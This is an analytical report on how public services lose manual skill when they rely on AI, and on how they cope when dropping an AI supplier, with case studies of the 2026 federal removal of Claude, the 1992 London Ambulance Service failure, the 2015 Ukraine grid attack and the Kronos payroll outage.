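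In the simulation, staff lose more skill when the AI is more reliable, because each failure makes everyone work by hand for one step and a reliable AI gives them less of this practice. The simulation doesn't include the harm those failures would do. Scheduled practice also helps staff keep their skills, without waiting for a failure. With an AI ability of 0.90, doing 20 per cent of tasks by hand raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

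Recovery can be slower than loss because learning depends on the skill that remains. If α and β are both 0.05, delegating everything reduces skill from 0.8 to 0.4 in 14 steps, but regaining it without AI takes 35. With the same values, going from zero skill to 0.5 takes about 92 steps. The paper puts this at about 2,000 steps, which would be right for reaching full skill if learning never sped up. Elsewhere it gives 77.8, which matches a start from 0.01 instead of zero. Its claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation seems to depend on the 2,000-step figure.

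These results come from the paper's assumptions and have little support in the data. The paper sets the forgetting rate separately for school exams, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and flying, using one measured decline for each. A formula with an adjustable rate can always match a single number. Some of those numbers also measure something other than forgetting. The 17 per cent gap between Bastani's students, for example, may reflect lessons they never learned. For flying, 38 per cent of pilots failed a task, and the paper treats this as a 38 per cent loss of ability.

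The main test against data used 102 national maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The equation explained 94.6 per cent of the variation with three adjustable numbers, while simpler formulas explained slightly more but needed 16 or 30 such numbers. But most of the variation in these scores is between countries, so a close fit doesn't show why scores fell over time. The test also used internet use as its measure of technology, which is a poor proxy for handing work to AI. With the learning and forgetting rates from this test, regaining the lost skill in the example above would actually take less time than losing it.

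The threshold is also less certain than the sharp drop suggests. Without random variation, a fully skilled group can stay fully skilled under the model's equations until the AI's ability reaches 1. In the simulation, people start with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is only slightly better, and a different starting skill might move the drop. The researchers call the threshold a hypothesis. For a dispatch centre, the more useful part of the model is the loop between less practice and more delegation, which managers could look for in their own records.

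One objection is that people use the time they save to learn something else. In a version of the model with two skills, total skill rose slightly when people put all the time they saved into the second skill, but both skills collapsed once the AI could do both. A payroll office might reasonably let its clerks lose practice at arithmetic while they get better at checking unusual cases, but that doesn't help if it needs the arithmetic during an outage.

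### How long each loss takes to reverse

The times below are rough judgements, since hardly anyone has measured recovery in public services.

| What the service has lost | What would restore it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Supervised shifts without the AI | Days to weeks |
| Printed forms and staff lists | Printing, if current data is available | Days |
| Spare radios and other equipment | Buying and installing replacements | Months |
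| Experienced staff | Rehiring them, or training new people | Months if they return, otherwise a year or more |
| A manual method that nobody remembers | Writing a new procedure, then training instructors and staff | Years |
| The capacity to handle higher demand by hand | More posts than the service has ever had | Years |

Repairs that can be made quickly often depend on others that take longer. New dispatch cards can be ready in a day, but they are of little use if the last person who understood them retired two years ago. Starting early therefore matters most for training staff and restoring procedures. A retired dispatcher might teach a colleague in a month what would otherwise take a year to work out.

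### Was the old fallback any good?

Many services were short of staff before they bought AI, and most American emergency call centres reported shortages in 2023. It is therefore fairer to compare today's manual fallback with the understaffed service that came before AI than with a fully staffed one. Suppose a centre could fill only 30 of its 40 posts and answered 75 per cent of its calls on time before it adopted AI. Five years later, its staff could answer 55 per cent on time by hand. Manual performance has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the other 25 points of the shortfall were there before AI. Even the 20 points may exaggerate AI's effect, because without it more dispatchers might have burned out and left.

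This is a good argument against blaming AI for the whole weakness. It is less reassuring for someone planning for an outage, because callers face the full 45-point shortfall whatever caused it. A service that was already struggling can also lose less ability before it can't cope at all. Before switching the AI on, a centre could record how many calls its staff can handle by hand, then repeat the measurement every year to separate the old weakness from the new one.

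## What happens when a government has to drop an AI supplier

A payroll office whose clerks have forgotten how to calculate wages may still be able to switch to another company's AI. Whether it can switch in time depends on how locked in it is to its current supplier. The US government tested this kind of lock-in on a large scale in 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

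### What ties a service to one model

The model itself can be the easiest part to replace, while changing everything that people have built around it is slower. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on the Pentagon's secure networks. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

A product built on a language model usually contains many *prompts*, the written instructions the model receives with each task. Engineers adjust them by trial and error until one model does what they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Suppose the dispatch vendor in the invented city has written 60 prompts, and an engineer needs a day to adapt each one to a new model and test it on past calls. The work would take one engineer 12 working weeks, or six engineers two weeks.

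Engineers also join prompts into workflows, in which ordinary software reads one answer and passes it to the next step. If the old model wrote "P2" for a second-priority call and the new one writes "Priority 2", the software might fail to put the call in the queue. Faults like this are easy to fix but hard to find without testing the whole workflow.

Extra engineers do less to speed up security approval. At the Pentagon, a new model must pass strict reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work there, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". A city would probably need only a lighter review before letting a new supplier handle callers' medical details, but dispatch couldn't use the new model until that review was complete.

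Notice periods and exit fees can make it hard for a customer to leave a supplier, but price was hardly an obstacle here. Anthropic had offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, as FedScoop reported in *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, and several competitors had made similar offers, so an agency could have bought a second licence for almost nothing. Keeping a second model ready to take over would have cost much more, because engineers would have had to maintain two sets of prompts and put both models through review.

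A government that drops an AI supplier also needs to keep its stored data. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) preserved its users' history when it turned Claude off, so staff didn't lose their earlier work. For a dispatch centre, the most useful data would be a set of past calls with the correct decision for each, which it could use to check any new model. If only the outgoing vendor has that set, the centre must build another before it can tell whether the replacement is safe.

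Staff also get used to a particular model's mistakes, and those who used it most have the most to relearn when it is replaced. This problem is separate from losing the skill to do the work themselves. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement makes different ones. A call-taker who has learned that the old model mishears street names may check every address but trust the new model's judgement of urgency, even if that is where the new model fails.

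Some customers don't know that they use the model. To review possible cyberattacks, the Department of Veterans Affairs had a product from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon's cloud. Cancelling every contract with Anthropic would not have revealed it. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, reporters checked 20 agencies' public lists of AI uses and found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half, which they considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using it.

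### Seven months to remove Claude

Trump gave the order on 27 February 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, uses it considered contrary to American values. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It argued that law and policy already barred the uses that worried Anthropic, and that a supplier should not set further limits.

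On 27 February, agencies that relied on Claude were given six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk the same day and gave the Pentagon six months too, until 27 August. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo giving commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which moved the deadline to 2 September. She also required contractors to stop using them on defence work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A second, almost identical memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

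Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May. On 9 July, when 98 days had passed, its research laboratory wrote to contractors, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the order from this letter had 54 days to comply. Even finding every use could be difficult where Claude was hidden inside other companies' products.

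Court rulings left it uncertain whether the removal would last. In late March, a federal judge in California ordered the government to withdraw the supply-chain designation while the case continued, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic against the wider federal restrictions. But the Pentagon had also used a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the blacklisting from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

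An agency in this position has to prepare to leave the supplier while keeping the option to return. HHS disabled Claude for its staff at once but called this temporary. It asked its divisions' information officers to identify which other systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, but told them not to change those systems yet. This seems a sensible way to handle a withdrawal that a court might reverse, but it works only if the service can do without the product in the meantime.

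### Why the Treasury found it easy

The Treasury's engineers mostly used Claude to help write software. A spokesman told FedScoop that their move to other products had "proceeded easily", and that they were already using OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and testing xAI's Grok. This was the department's own assessment, made within days of the order, but it is believable because the code stays in the department's files whichever assistant helped to write it, and engineers can test it before use. They can also write code without an assistant, though more slowly.

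The State Department was better prepared, perhaps without expecting a ban. Thousands of its staff use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, draft and translate. StateChat already ran on several models, so officials could remove Claude and keep the rest. Staff kept the same interface, and the other models had already passed whatever review the department required. An anonymous source who knew the system told FedScoop that the order had validated this design.

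NASA had no such obvious replacement. It listed two chatbots that used an older version of Claude. One, a pilot at the Goddard Space Flight Center, helped staff edit documents and understand code. The other, planned for the Langley Research Center, was for sensitive but unclassified information. A spokeswoman said that NASA was evaluating its AI systems and would meet the six-month requirement. Losing the two chatbots would be inconvenient but unlikely to stop a space mission.

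The Office of Personnel Management was still testing Claude and expected no effect on its work. HHS had given the tool to its entire staff only two months earlier, in December, so its offices had little time to reorganise around it. In most of the civilian cases, the AI probably only helped staff with their work, so the agencies' quick exits are weak evidence of how a service would cope after cutting staff or rewriting its procedures around one model.

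### Maven and the competing accounts

The Pentagon's main difficulty was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence. Analysts use it to go through satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible military targets. Claude and other language models then processed the information and helped write one-page reports for commanders. Kahn said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

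Until that February, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks with Anthropic, recalled warning Hegseth about this. He said it was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders when they discovered they might depend so heavily on one provider, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026). Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in the week of Trump's order, xAI became the second company to win approval. Approval didn't mean that its model was already installed and had replaced Claude.

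Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, two people familiar with the system told Reuters (carried by CNA), and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

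Parts of the military could drop Claude sooner. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude within Maven. He was describing a policy, so his statement doesn't show how much the Marines had used Claude before or what they used instead.

Accounts conflict over how the removal ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude in the week before it announced the end of its use. They said staff used it for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and that it supported operations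 against Iran. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 summarised the BBC's report in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

Much of this could be true at once, since Michael had acknowledged that a tenth of the work remained. The accounts conflict most over Maven. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of the platform, but TVN24's summary doesn't make clear whether they meant in that final week. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies could also exempt critical work with no workable alternative. An exemption might explain late use, but the BBC found no stated reason for the delay.

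The Pentagon missed Hegseth's original deadline of 27 August by more than a month, but it may have missed the final deadline of 29 September by only days.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with others such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir has a strong interest in this being true. Its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, and Sankar said customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Michael, who said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better", was defending his own department's decision. Kahn, who has left the Pentagon, told the BBC that the late finish showed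 how hard it can be to remove an integrated model.

The claim of no impact could be right, but Stan's account of the interview includes no measurements to support it. A convincing test would give both models the same week of intelligence reports, then compare how long analysts using each took and what they missed. This would require recording Claude's results before removing it. A dispatch centre changing suppliers would likewise need to record the old system's results while it still had access, so that it could compare the new system with it.

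The Pentagon also became more committed to Palantir while it was removing Anthropic. In March, it reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted that Maven still used Claude. Using several models inside one platform protects the Pentagon if it loses a model supplier, but not if it has to drop the platform. It would then have to move its data and workflows, and its analysts would have to change their habits, all at the same time.

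### A suspension without a phase-out

In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic then said it would disable both for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* on 13 June. American customers were affected too, although the order concerned exports. A government could therefore lose an AI system through a rule that wasn't aimed at its own use, and without the six months that Trump had allowed for replacing Claude.

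The June suspension is good evidence that access to a model can end abruptly, but weak evidence about what then happens to a service that depends on it. Anthropic had published its safety documentation for the two models only on 9 June, so most customers would have had a few days to try them. That is too little time to build many workflows, let staff go or discard the previous system, and customers could presumably return to the model they had used the week before. If Anthropic had instead disabled a model that dispatch centres had used for three years, the centres might have had neither the old software nor enough people to take the calls.

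Ten days later, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked this loss to the Pentagon's dispute. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so some of its staff had evidently obtained a new Anthropic model while the department was trying to remove the company's products. One source in the BBC's report likewise said that Pentagon staff had used Claude tools, including the Mythos models, throughout the dispute. A ban on a supplier may be hard to enforce when its next model is better than the approved alternatives.

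### Replacing an AI is not the same as doing without one

The Claude withdrawal is good news for governments worried about being trapped by a single AI company. Even the Pentagon, where Claude had been the only model cleared for classified work, reported a complete exit in a little over seven months, though lock-in made the change slow and presumably expensive. The Pentagon also ended up with several suppliers instead of one, and Michael said relying on one had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

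The circumstances made the switch much easier. Claude kept working at the Pentagon while engineers prepared its replacements, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move, according to Clubic. The other suppliers' models were also working. If an outage or another legal order had stopped those models at the same time, the agencies would have had nowhere to move the work.

The alternatives to Claude might also have been unavailable for the same reason. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use, although his company had agreed to allow any lawful use. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks soon afterwards, then added surveillance limits after a backlash. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused the Pentagon's terms, having four possible suppliers would have been little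 better than having one. A buyer checking whether its suppliers are independent should compare their conditions of use as well as their data centres.

None of the agencies in these accounts had to hand the AI's work back to people permanently. Judging by Sankar's figures, that would have been very different for the Pentagon from changing suppliers. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person using AI can now do it in four hours. To finish one such plan every day by the old method, the military would need 14 teams of 50, or 700 people, working without days off. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT did not test whether the military has 700 people who could do this. Sankar has reason to make the saving look large, however, and a military without AI might simply plan fewer strikes.

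The less notice a supplier gives, the longer staff have to do the work by hand. If switching takes 30 weeks and the supplier gives 26 weeks' notice, staff have to cover four weeks. With no notice, they have to cover all 30. The Pentagon would surely have hurried its reviews if Claude had become unavailable overnight, so seven months is probably too long an estimate for an emergency. But even if switching took a tenth of that time, a dispatch centre would need people to answer calls for three weeks.

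## What running a service by hand takes

A dispatch centre has to complete six steps to work without its AI for three weeks and then return to it. Someone has to notice that the system has failed, and someone has to decide to stop using it. Managers then have to reach extra staff, give them current records and reduce the work to what they can handle. When the system comes back, staff have to enter everything they did by hand, without losing a case or recording it twice. The fallback can fail at any of these steps. The clearest examples are an ambulance service, three electricity companies and the customers of a payroll supplier, although none of their systems used AI.

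### From the first sign to the last paper card

Staff at a dispatch centre notice a blank screen within a few seconds, but they can take a day to notice that a system is still running but working badly, because they treat each odd result as a one-off and correct it. They notice sooner if they have something to compare the system with, such as the telephone exchange's own count of calls.

It is hard to decide when to switch to paper, because paper is certain to be worse than a working computer and the computer might recover at any moment. A supervisor who expects it back in 15 minutes may be right to wait, but if she reasons the same way four times in a row, the centre loses an hour. A rule such as "go to paper after ten minutes" prevents this, but only if the night supervisor can apply it without a director's approval.

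Calling in off-duty staff uses up their rest. Suppose a centre employs 51 dispatchers and normally has 12 on duty, so each works about 40 hours a week. If working from cards takes 20 people at a time, the same 51 must average 66 hours. They might do that for a week, but hardly for three. Managers can't call them in at all if the only list of home telephone numbers is in the rota software that has just failed.

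Records go out of date at different speeds. A printed street index is good for years and a staff list for weeks, but a list of ambulance locations is useless within minutes. Dispatchers can rebuild that list by radioing every crew, as long as the radios work and somebody has time.

The fifth step is to run at reduced volume, which means choosing what to leave undone. Some bodies can order work postponed, as Brazil's National Council of Justice did when it suspended legal deadlines during the Microsoft outage. A dispatch centre can delay its response to calls about barking dogs, but that won't be enough if the heart attack calls alone are more than its staff can handle.

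Going back to the computer takes staff away from the service again, because somebody has to type in the paper records while calls keep arriving. A card entered twice may send a second ambulance, and a lost card may leave a patient without follow-up. Numbered cards and a fixed changeover time prevent most of these errors. It also helps if the software lets staff enter the time when something happened, since otherwise an afternoon's calls will all appear to have come in when they were typed.

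### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

The London Ambulance Service covered about 6.8 million residents and received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how it dispatched ambulances using paper forms. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end checked for duplicates and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions of London. The allocator chose an ambulance, using a box of forms that recorded where each vehicle was, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or had a radio operator call the crew. This was supposed to take no more than three minutes, and managers hoped a computer could do it in under one minute in simple cases.

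For some months, the service used the computer and paper together. Call-takers typed in each call, the system printed it, and allocators could reject the ambulance the computer proposed. At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, managers took away the paper and the boxes, rearranged the control room and told staff to use only the computer's choices. The software had 81 known faults at the time, two of them serious.

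The computer kept running that day, but it never had the almost perfect information it needed about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. The radio network had blind spots and bottlenecks, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong status button or none at all. Early in the morning, staff could cope with the resulting mistakes. As calls increased, the system lost track of more ambulances, sending two to the same patient or a distant one when a nearer one was free. It produced a warning message for each inconsistency, and warnings that nobody dealt with produced more warnings. The growing list slowed the computer, and messages scrolled off the top of the screen before anyone read them. People still waiting for an ambulance rang again, and the average wait for a call to be answered peaked at about ten minutes. The service carried fewer patients on both days than on an average day that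 October.

Staff went back to the mixed method on the afternoon of 27 October, more than 24 hours after the change. Callers were waiting ten minutes on the first day, so staff must have known something was badly wrong long before they switched back. Most of the delay was probably spent deciding to do so. The inquiry found that senior managers were under constant pressure to make the project succeed, which probably made it harder to give up.

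The mixed method then worked reasonably well for a week, with extra call-takers on every shift. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer slowed down and locked up. Restarting it didn't help, and staff couldn't print the calls it held. They listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had accounted for every call, took advice from senior managers, and switched entirely to paper, telephone and radio. Few calls come in at that hour, so there was little disruption.

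Three weeks before the crash, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance, and this eventually brought the system down. A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the automatic switch only for the paperless version of the system, and nobody had tested it with printers attached.

Staff could go back to paper because they had relied on it until very recently. They had probably worked entirely on paper until early that year, and the paperless system ran for only about a day and a half. Ambulance stations were still used to choosing which crew to send. The inquiry found that skills in using the computer had decayed, because the service had trained people long before the launch.

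The service was still using paper when the inquiry reported in February 1993. Everybody who gave evidence considered paper inefficient and wanted a computer, though the inquiry thought a complete replacement could take four years. The inquiry pointed out that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although newspapers had linked the October delays to deaths. The service could work on paper for months because it still had roughly the staff and habits that the method required. A centre that had been organised around a working computer for ten years would not have had that staff or those habits.

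### Ukraine's power distributors, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which draws on interviews with the companies' staff, found that the attackers had broken in remotely and operated the breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. Operators at one company noticed the failure quickly because, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they saw the cursors moving on their own screens as the attackers opened the breakers.

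The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They wiped computers, set backup power supplies to switch off, and tied up one company's call centre with thousands of calls. They also corrupted the small devices that passed commands from the control room to the substations. This mattered most, as SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains, because operators then couldn't close the breakers remotely even if they got their workstations back. (SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC shares information about threats among North American electricity companies.)

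So the companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, reconnected 80,000 customers in about three and a half hours. Counts of affected substations range from at least 27 to more than 50. The higher number is more likely, since Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30.

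More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations by hand because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take about 210 people working 40 hours a week. The companies may have managed with fewer by keeping crews on call instead of on site, but a utility that plans for only the six hours will badly underestimate the staff it needs.

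Switching by hand worked partly because a local grid mostly stays as people leave it. Operators normally monitor and control substations through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. SANS points out that losing SCADA doesn't by itself cut off anyone's electricity, because power keeps flowing until something opens a breaker. A crew that had closed one breaker could therefore move on to the next. Dispatchers, by contrast, have to make a new decision for every call.

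SANS also warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. They may have too few field staff to reach the substations, or staff who have never switched one manually. If software constantly adjusts batteries and solar panels to keep the voltage steady, staff would also have to keep making those adjustments after closing a breaker, and they may not be able to do it fast enough.

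Automation doesn't always remove the option of running a service by hand, though. The US energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid studied how a group of utilities would restart the grid after a blackout without SCADA or similar control software (FERC and NERC, 2017). They found that all the utilities could still carry out their plans, but the work would take longer, especially the later steps and those that need a lot of coordination. Some had planned for exactly this situation, and others had prepared for similar emergencies. This is encouraging, but a study of preparations is weaker evidence than a real restart.

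The US Senate approved a bill to protect the grid with deliberately low-tech equipment that a hacker would have to physically touch to tamper with. Daily Energy Insider's *Senate approves bill seeking low tech solutions to thwart grid hackers* reported that the bill was partly inspired by Ukraine, which it said had kept its grid running thanks to manual technology. That slightly overstates the technology's role, since 225,000 customers lost power, though the manual controls kept the blackout short.

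### The Kronos payroll outage, 2021

On 11 December 2021, the American company UKG discovered ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, in the cloud service that hosted some of its Kronos timekeeping and payroll products. The affected customers included hospitals, city governments and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subway and buses. UKG told customers that repairs could take several weeks and that they should make other arrangements. The last customers got the main functions back around 22 January 2022, six weeks after the discovery.

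Many of these employers could still send money to their employees' banks, but they didn't know how many hours each person had worked. Some repeated an earlier pay run. Others paid people for their scheduled hours or an estimate, and promised to correct the difference later. Either method gets overtime wrong. If a nurse worked 60 hours in a fortnight before Christmas, but her employer copied a fortnight in which she had worked 40, she would be underpaid by 20 hours. A colleague whose hours were the reverse would be overpaid. In January, transit workers sued the MTA, claiming it hadn't paid them for overtime worked since the outage.

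Payroll staff can work from estimates because most people earn roughly what they earned last month, and wrong payments can be corrected later. Ambulance dispatchers can't use last Monday's calls to work out where ambulances are needed tonight, and a later correction doesn't help a patient whose ambulance went to the wrong street.

The errors grow quickly if an employer keeps repeating the same run. In the invented city, about 300 of the 30,000 employees start, leave or change grade each month. The first repeated run pays those 300 people wrongly. The second pays 600 wrongly, because the first 300 are still being paid wrongly, and the third 900. The clerks then have 1,800 payments to correct, and after six months they have 6,300, not counting overtime. The payroll office can manage one or two repeated runs, but a cleaner with no savings could miss the rent after one short payment.

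Correcting pay also requires a record of the hours people actually worked. Employers whose staff filled in paper timesheets from the first day could enter them in January and calculate what they owed. If a manager didn't start timesheets until the second week, the first week's overtime had to be worked out from memory.

### How a backlog grows and shrinks

Much government work, such as processing benefit claims, can wait longer than an ambulance call but can't be done by repeating last month's results. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and can process only 400 by hand. The backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 6,000 after ten days. If the restored system can process 1,200 cases a day, the backlog shrinks by 200 a day and takes 30 days to clear, or three days for each day of outage.

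Individual cases wait less time than those 30 days suggest. If staff take cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is six days, for a case that arrives at the end of the fourth day and reaches the front of the queue at the end of the tenth. With these numbers, the longest wait is always 60 per cent of the length of the outage, so if the office considers a wait of more than three days unacceptable, its endurance is five days.

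Sorting cases by urgency can greatly extend how long an office can run by hand. If 300 of the 1,000 daily cases are urgent and staff can handle 400, they can do all the urgent ones and 100 others for as long as they can keep up the pace. The backlog still grows by 600 a day, but it contains only cases that can wait. Somebody has to recognise the urgent cases, though, and the office may have given that job to its AI.

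Some of the assumptions are optimistic. Tired staff won't process 400 cases a day for long, and people who are waiting phone to ask why, as they did in London. The calculation also leaves out the last step of the fallback, which is entering the 4,000 cases the office handled by hand during the outage. If entering each one takes a quarter of the work of a new case, this adds the equivalent of 1,000 cases, or five days.

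Spare capacity matters most. With 50 cases a day to spare instead of 200, clearing the 6,000 would take 120 days, and another outage might well happen before then. If the office can rent more computing power for a week, the AI software might clear the backlog in a day or two, though cases that need a person's approval would still have to wait.

### What the recoveries had in common

People in all three cases still had a method that worked without the failed system. The London staff had used theirs within the past year, and electricity companies routinely send crews to substations. Staff could lose such a method if an AI works reliably for long enough. London's paperless system failed on its first day, when staff still remembered the old method, but a reliable AI might first fail after eight years, when few of the staff have ever worked without it.

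People could also operate the equipment directly. The Ukrainian breakers had a manual mode, and the London ambulances had voice radios. A water utility's AI-controlled valves might accept commands only over the network, and then a crew sent to the site couldn't operate them. AI control doesn't require this design, and a buyer can insist on a handle, but a handle costs money and seems unnecessary while the software works.

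London's voice tapes and the Kronos customers' earlier pay run gave them a record of the work outside the failed system. If an AI answers the telephone, the recording, the transcript and the decision may all be on the vendor's servers, and an outage would then leave staff without the system or the means to check what it had missed. Having the software copy its open cases to a separate computer every few minutes would solve most of this cheaply.

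The available staff could also handle the amount of manual work. The London crash came in the middle of the night, a Ukrainian crew had to close each breaker only once, and payroll clerks could copy instead of starting from scratch. A service that has used AI to take on more cases, or to make adjustments every second, would need its staff to do work that no staff had ever done.

Finally, the failure was usually obvious. Screens locked, cursors moved on their own, or the supplier announced that its service was down. The exception was 26 October 1992, when the London computer kept proposing ambulances and the service took more than a day to abandon it. An AI system could be even harder to doubt, since a language model working from wrong information about an ambulance can still give a fluent reason for sending it. Dispatchers would have to check the system's information against what crews told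 them by radio, but in London that day they had instructions to keep radio conversation to a minimum.

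## When many services need restoring at once

When the London Ambulance Service's computer crashed in 1992, the fault stopped only one service, so its managers did not have to compete with other services for the people who could help. The invented city's dispatch centre, payroll office and water utility may each have a fallback that works, and the city may have enough engineers to restore any one of them in two days. But if all three failed at once, their managers would call the same engineers on the same morning and compete for other shared resources, such as spare generators.

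### Thirty services and ten specialists

Suppose 30 public services lose their AI on the same day. Restoring each one takes 20 specialist-days of work, and the state has ten specialists, who work together on one service at a time. They restore a service every two days, so the first is back on day 2 and the last on day 60. If each service can run by hand for 14 days, 23 of the 30 will not be restored in time.

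The same thirty failures would do little harm if they came about twelve days apart. The specialists would finish each repair in two days, long before any fallback ran out. They would be busy for only 16 per cent of the year, and budget reviewers might well conclude that the state employs too many of them. The repair work comes to 600 specialist-days in both cases, but the services' combined time to restoration rises from 60 days if they fail separately to 930 if they fail together, including 552 days after their fallbacks have run out.

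More specialists or longer-lasting fallbacks would change the result as follows:

| Specialists | Days each service can run by hand | Services back in time | Services back too late | Combined days past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 7 | 23 | 552 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 136 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 16 | 272 |
| 20 | 28 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| 43 | 14 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the number of specialists saves as many services as doubling endurance, and it also shortens the wait for the rest. But saving all thirty services by hiring alone would take 43 specialists, who would be busy for about 4 per cent of an ordinary year, and few finance ministries would pay for that. Longer endurance may be cheaper, especially where it only means printing forms and keeping staff in practice.

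The order of repair matters too. A minister who wanted every department to see some progress might divide the ten specialists equally among the thirty services. All thirty would then come back on day 60, which would be too late for all of them.

Choosing an order is harder when some services can wait longer than others. Suppose ten of the thirty can run by hand for 4 days, ten for 14 and ten for 60. If the specialists start with the 60-day services, they restore only those ten in time. If they start with the 4-day services, they restore two of those and all ten of the 60-day services in time, for a total of 12. They can raise the total to 17 by restoring two 4-day services and then five 14-day services before the rest. But the other eight 4-day services, whose fallbacks have already run out, then come back ten days later than if the specialists had restored all the 4-day services first. If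 one of those eight is ambulance dispatch, the order that restores only 12 services in time may be better.

The model may overstate how quickly services return, because ten people working on one repair may get in each other's way. If only two can usefully work on each repair, each of the five pairs takes ten days per service, and five services are back within the 14 days. The model also leaves out the effect of practice, which would speed up later repairs. If each repair takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, the last service returns after about 31 days instead of 60. Even then, only eight are back in time, one more than in the original model, because most of the time saved comes late in the queue.

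Services may also not need to queue for specialists. When Microsoft repaired its gateways in November 2026, most customers got their email back without needing their own engineer. Services queue when the fault has damaged something in each of them, as the CrowdStrike update did machine by machine, or when a supplier has permanently withdrawn and each service needs a replacement. The model therefore fits an AI developer's sudden, permanent withdrawal much better than an ordinary outage.

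### Reserves that several plans count

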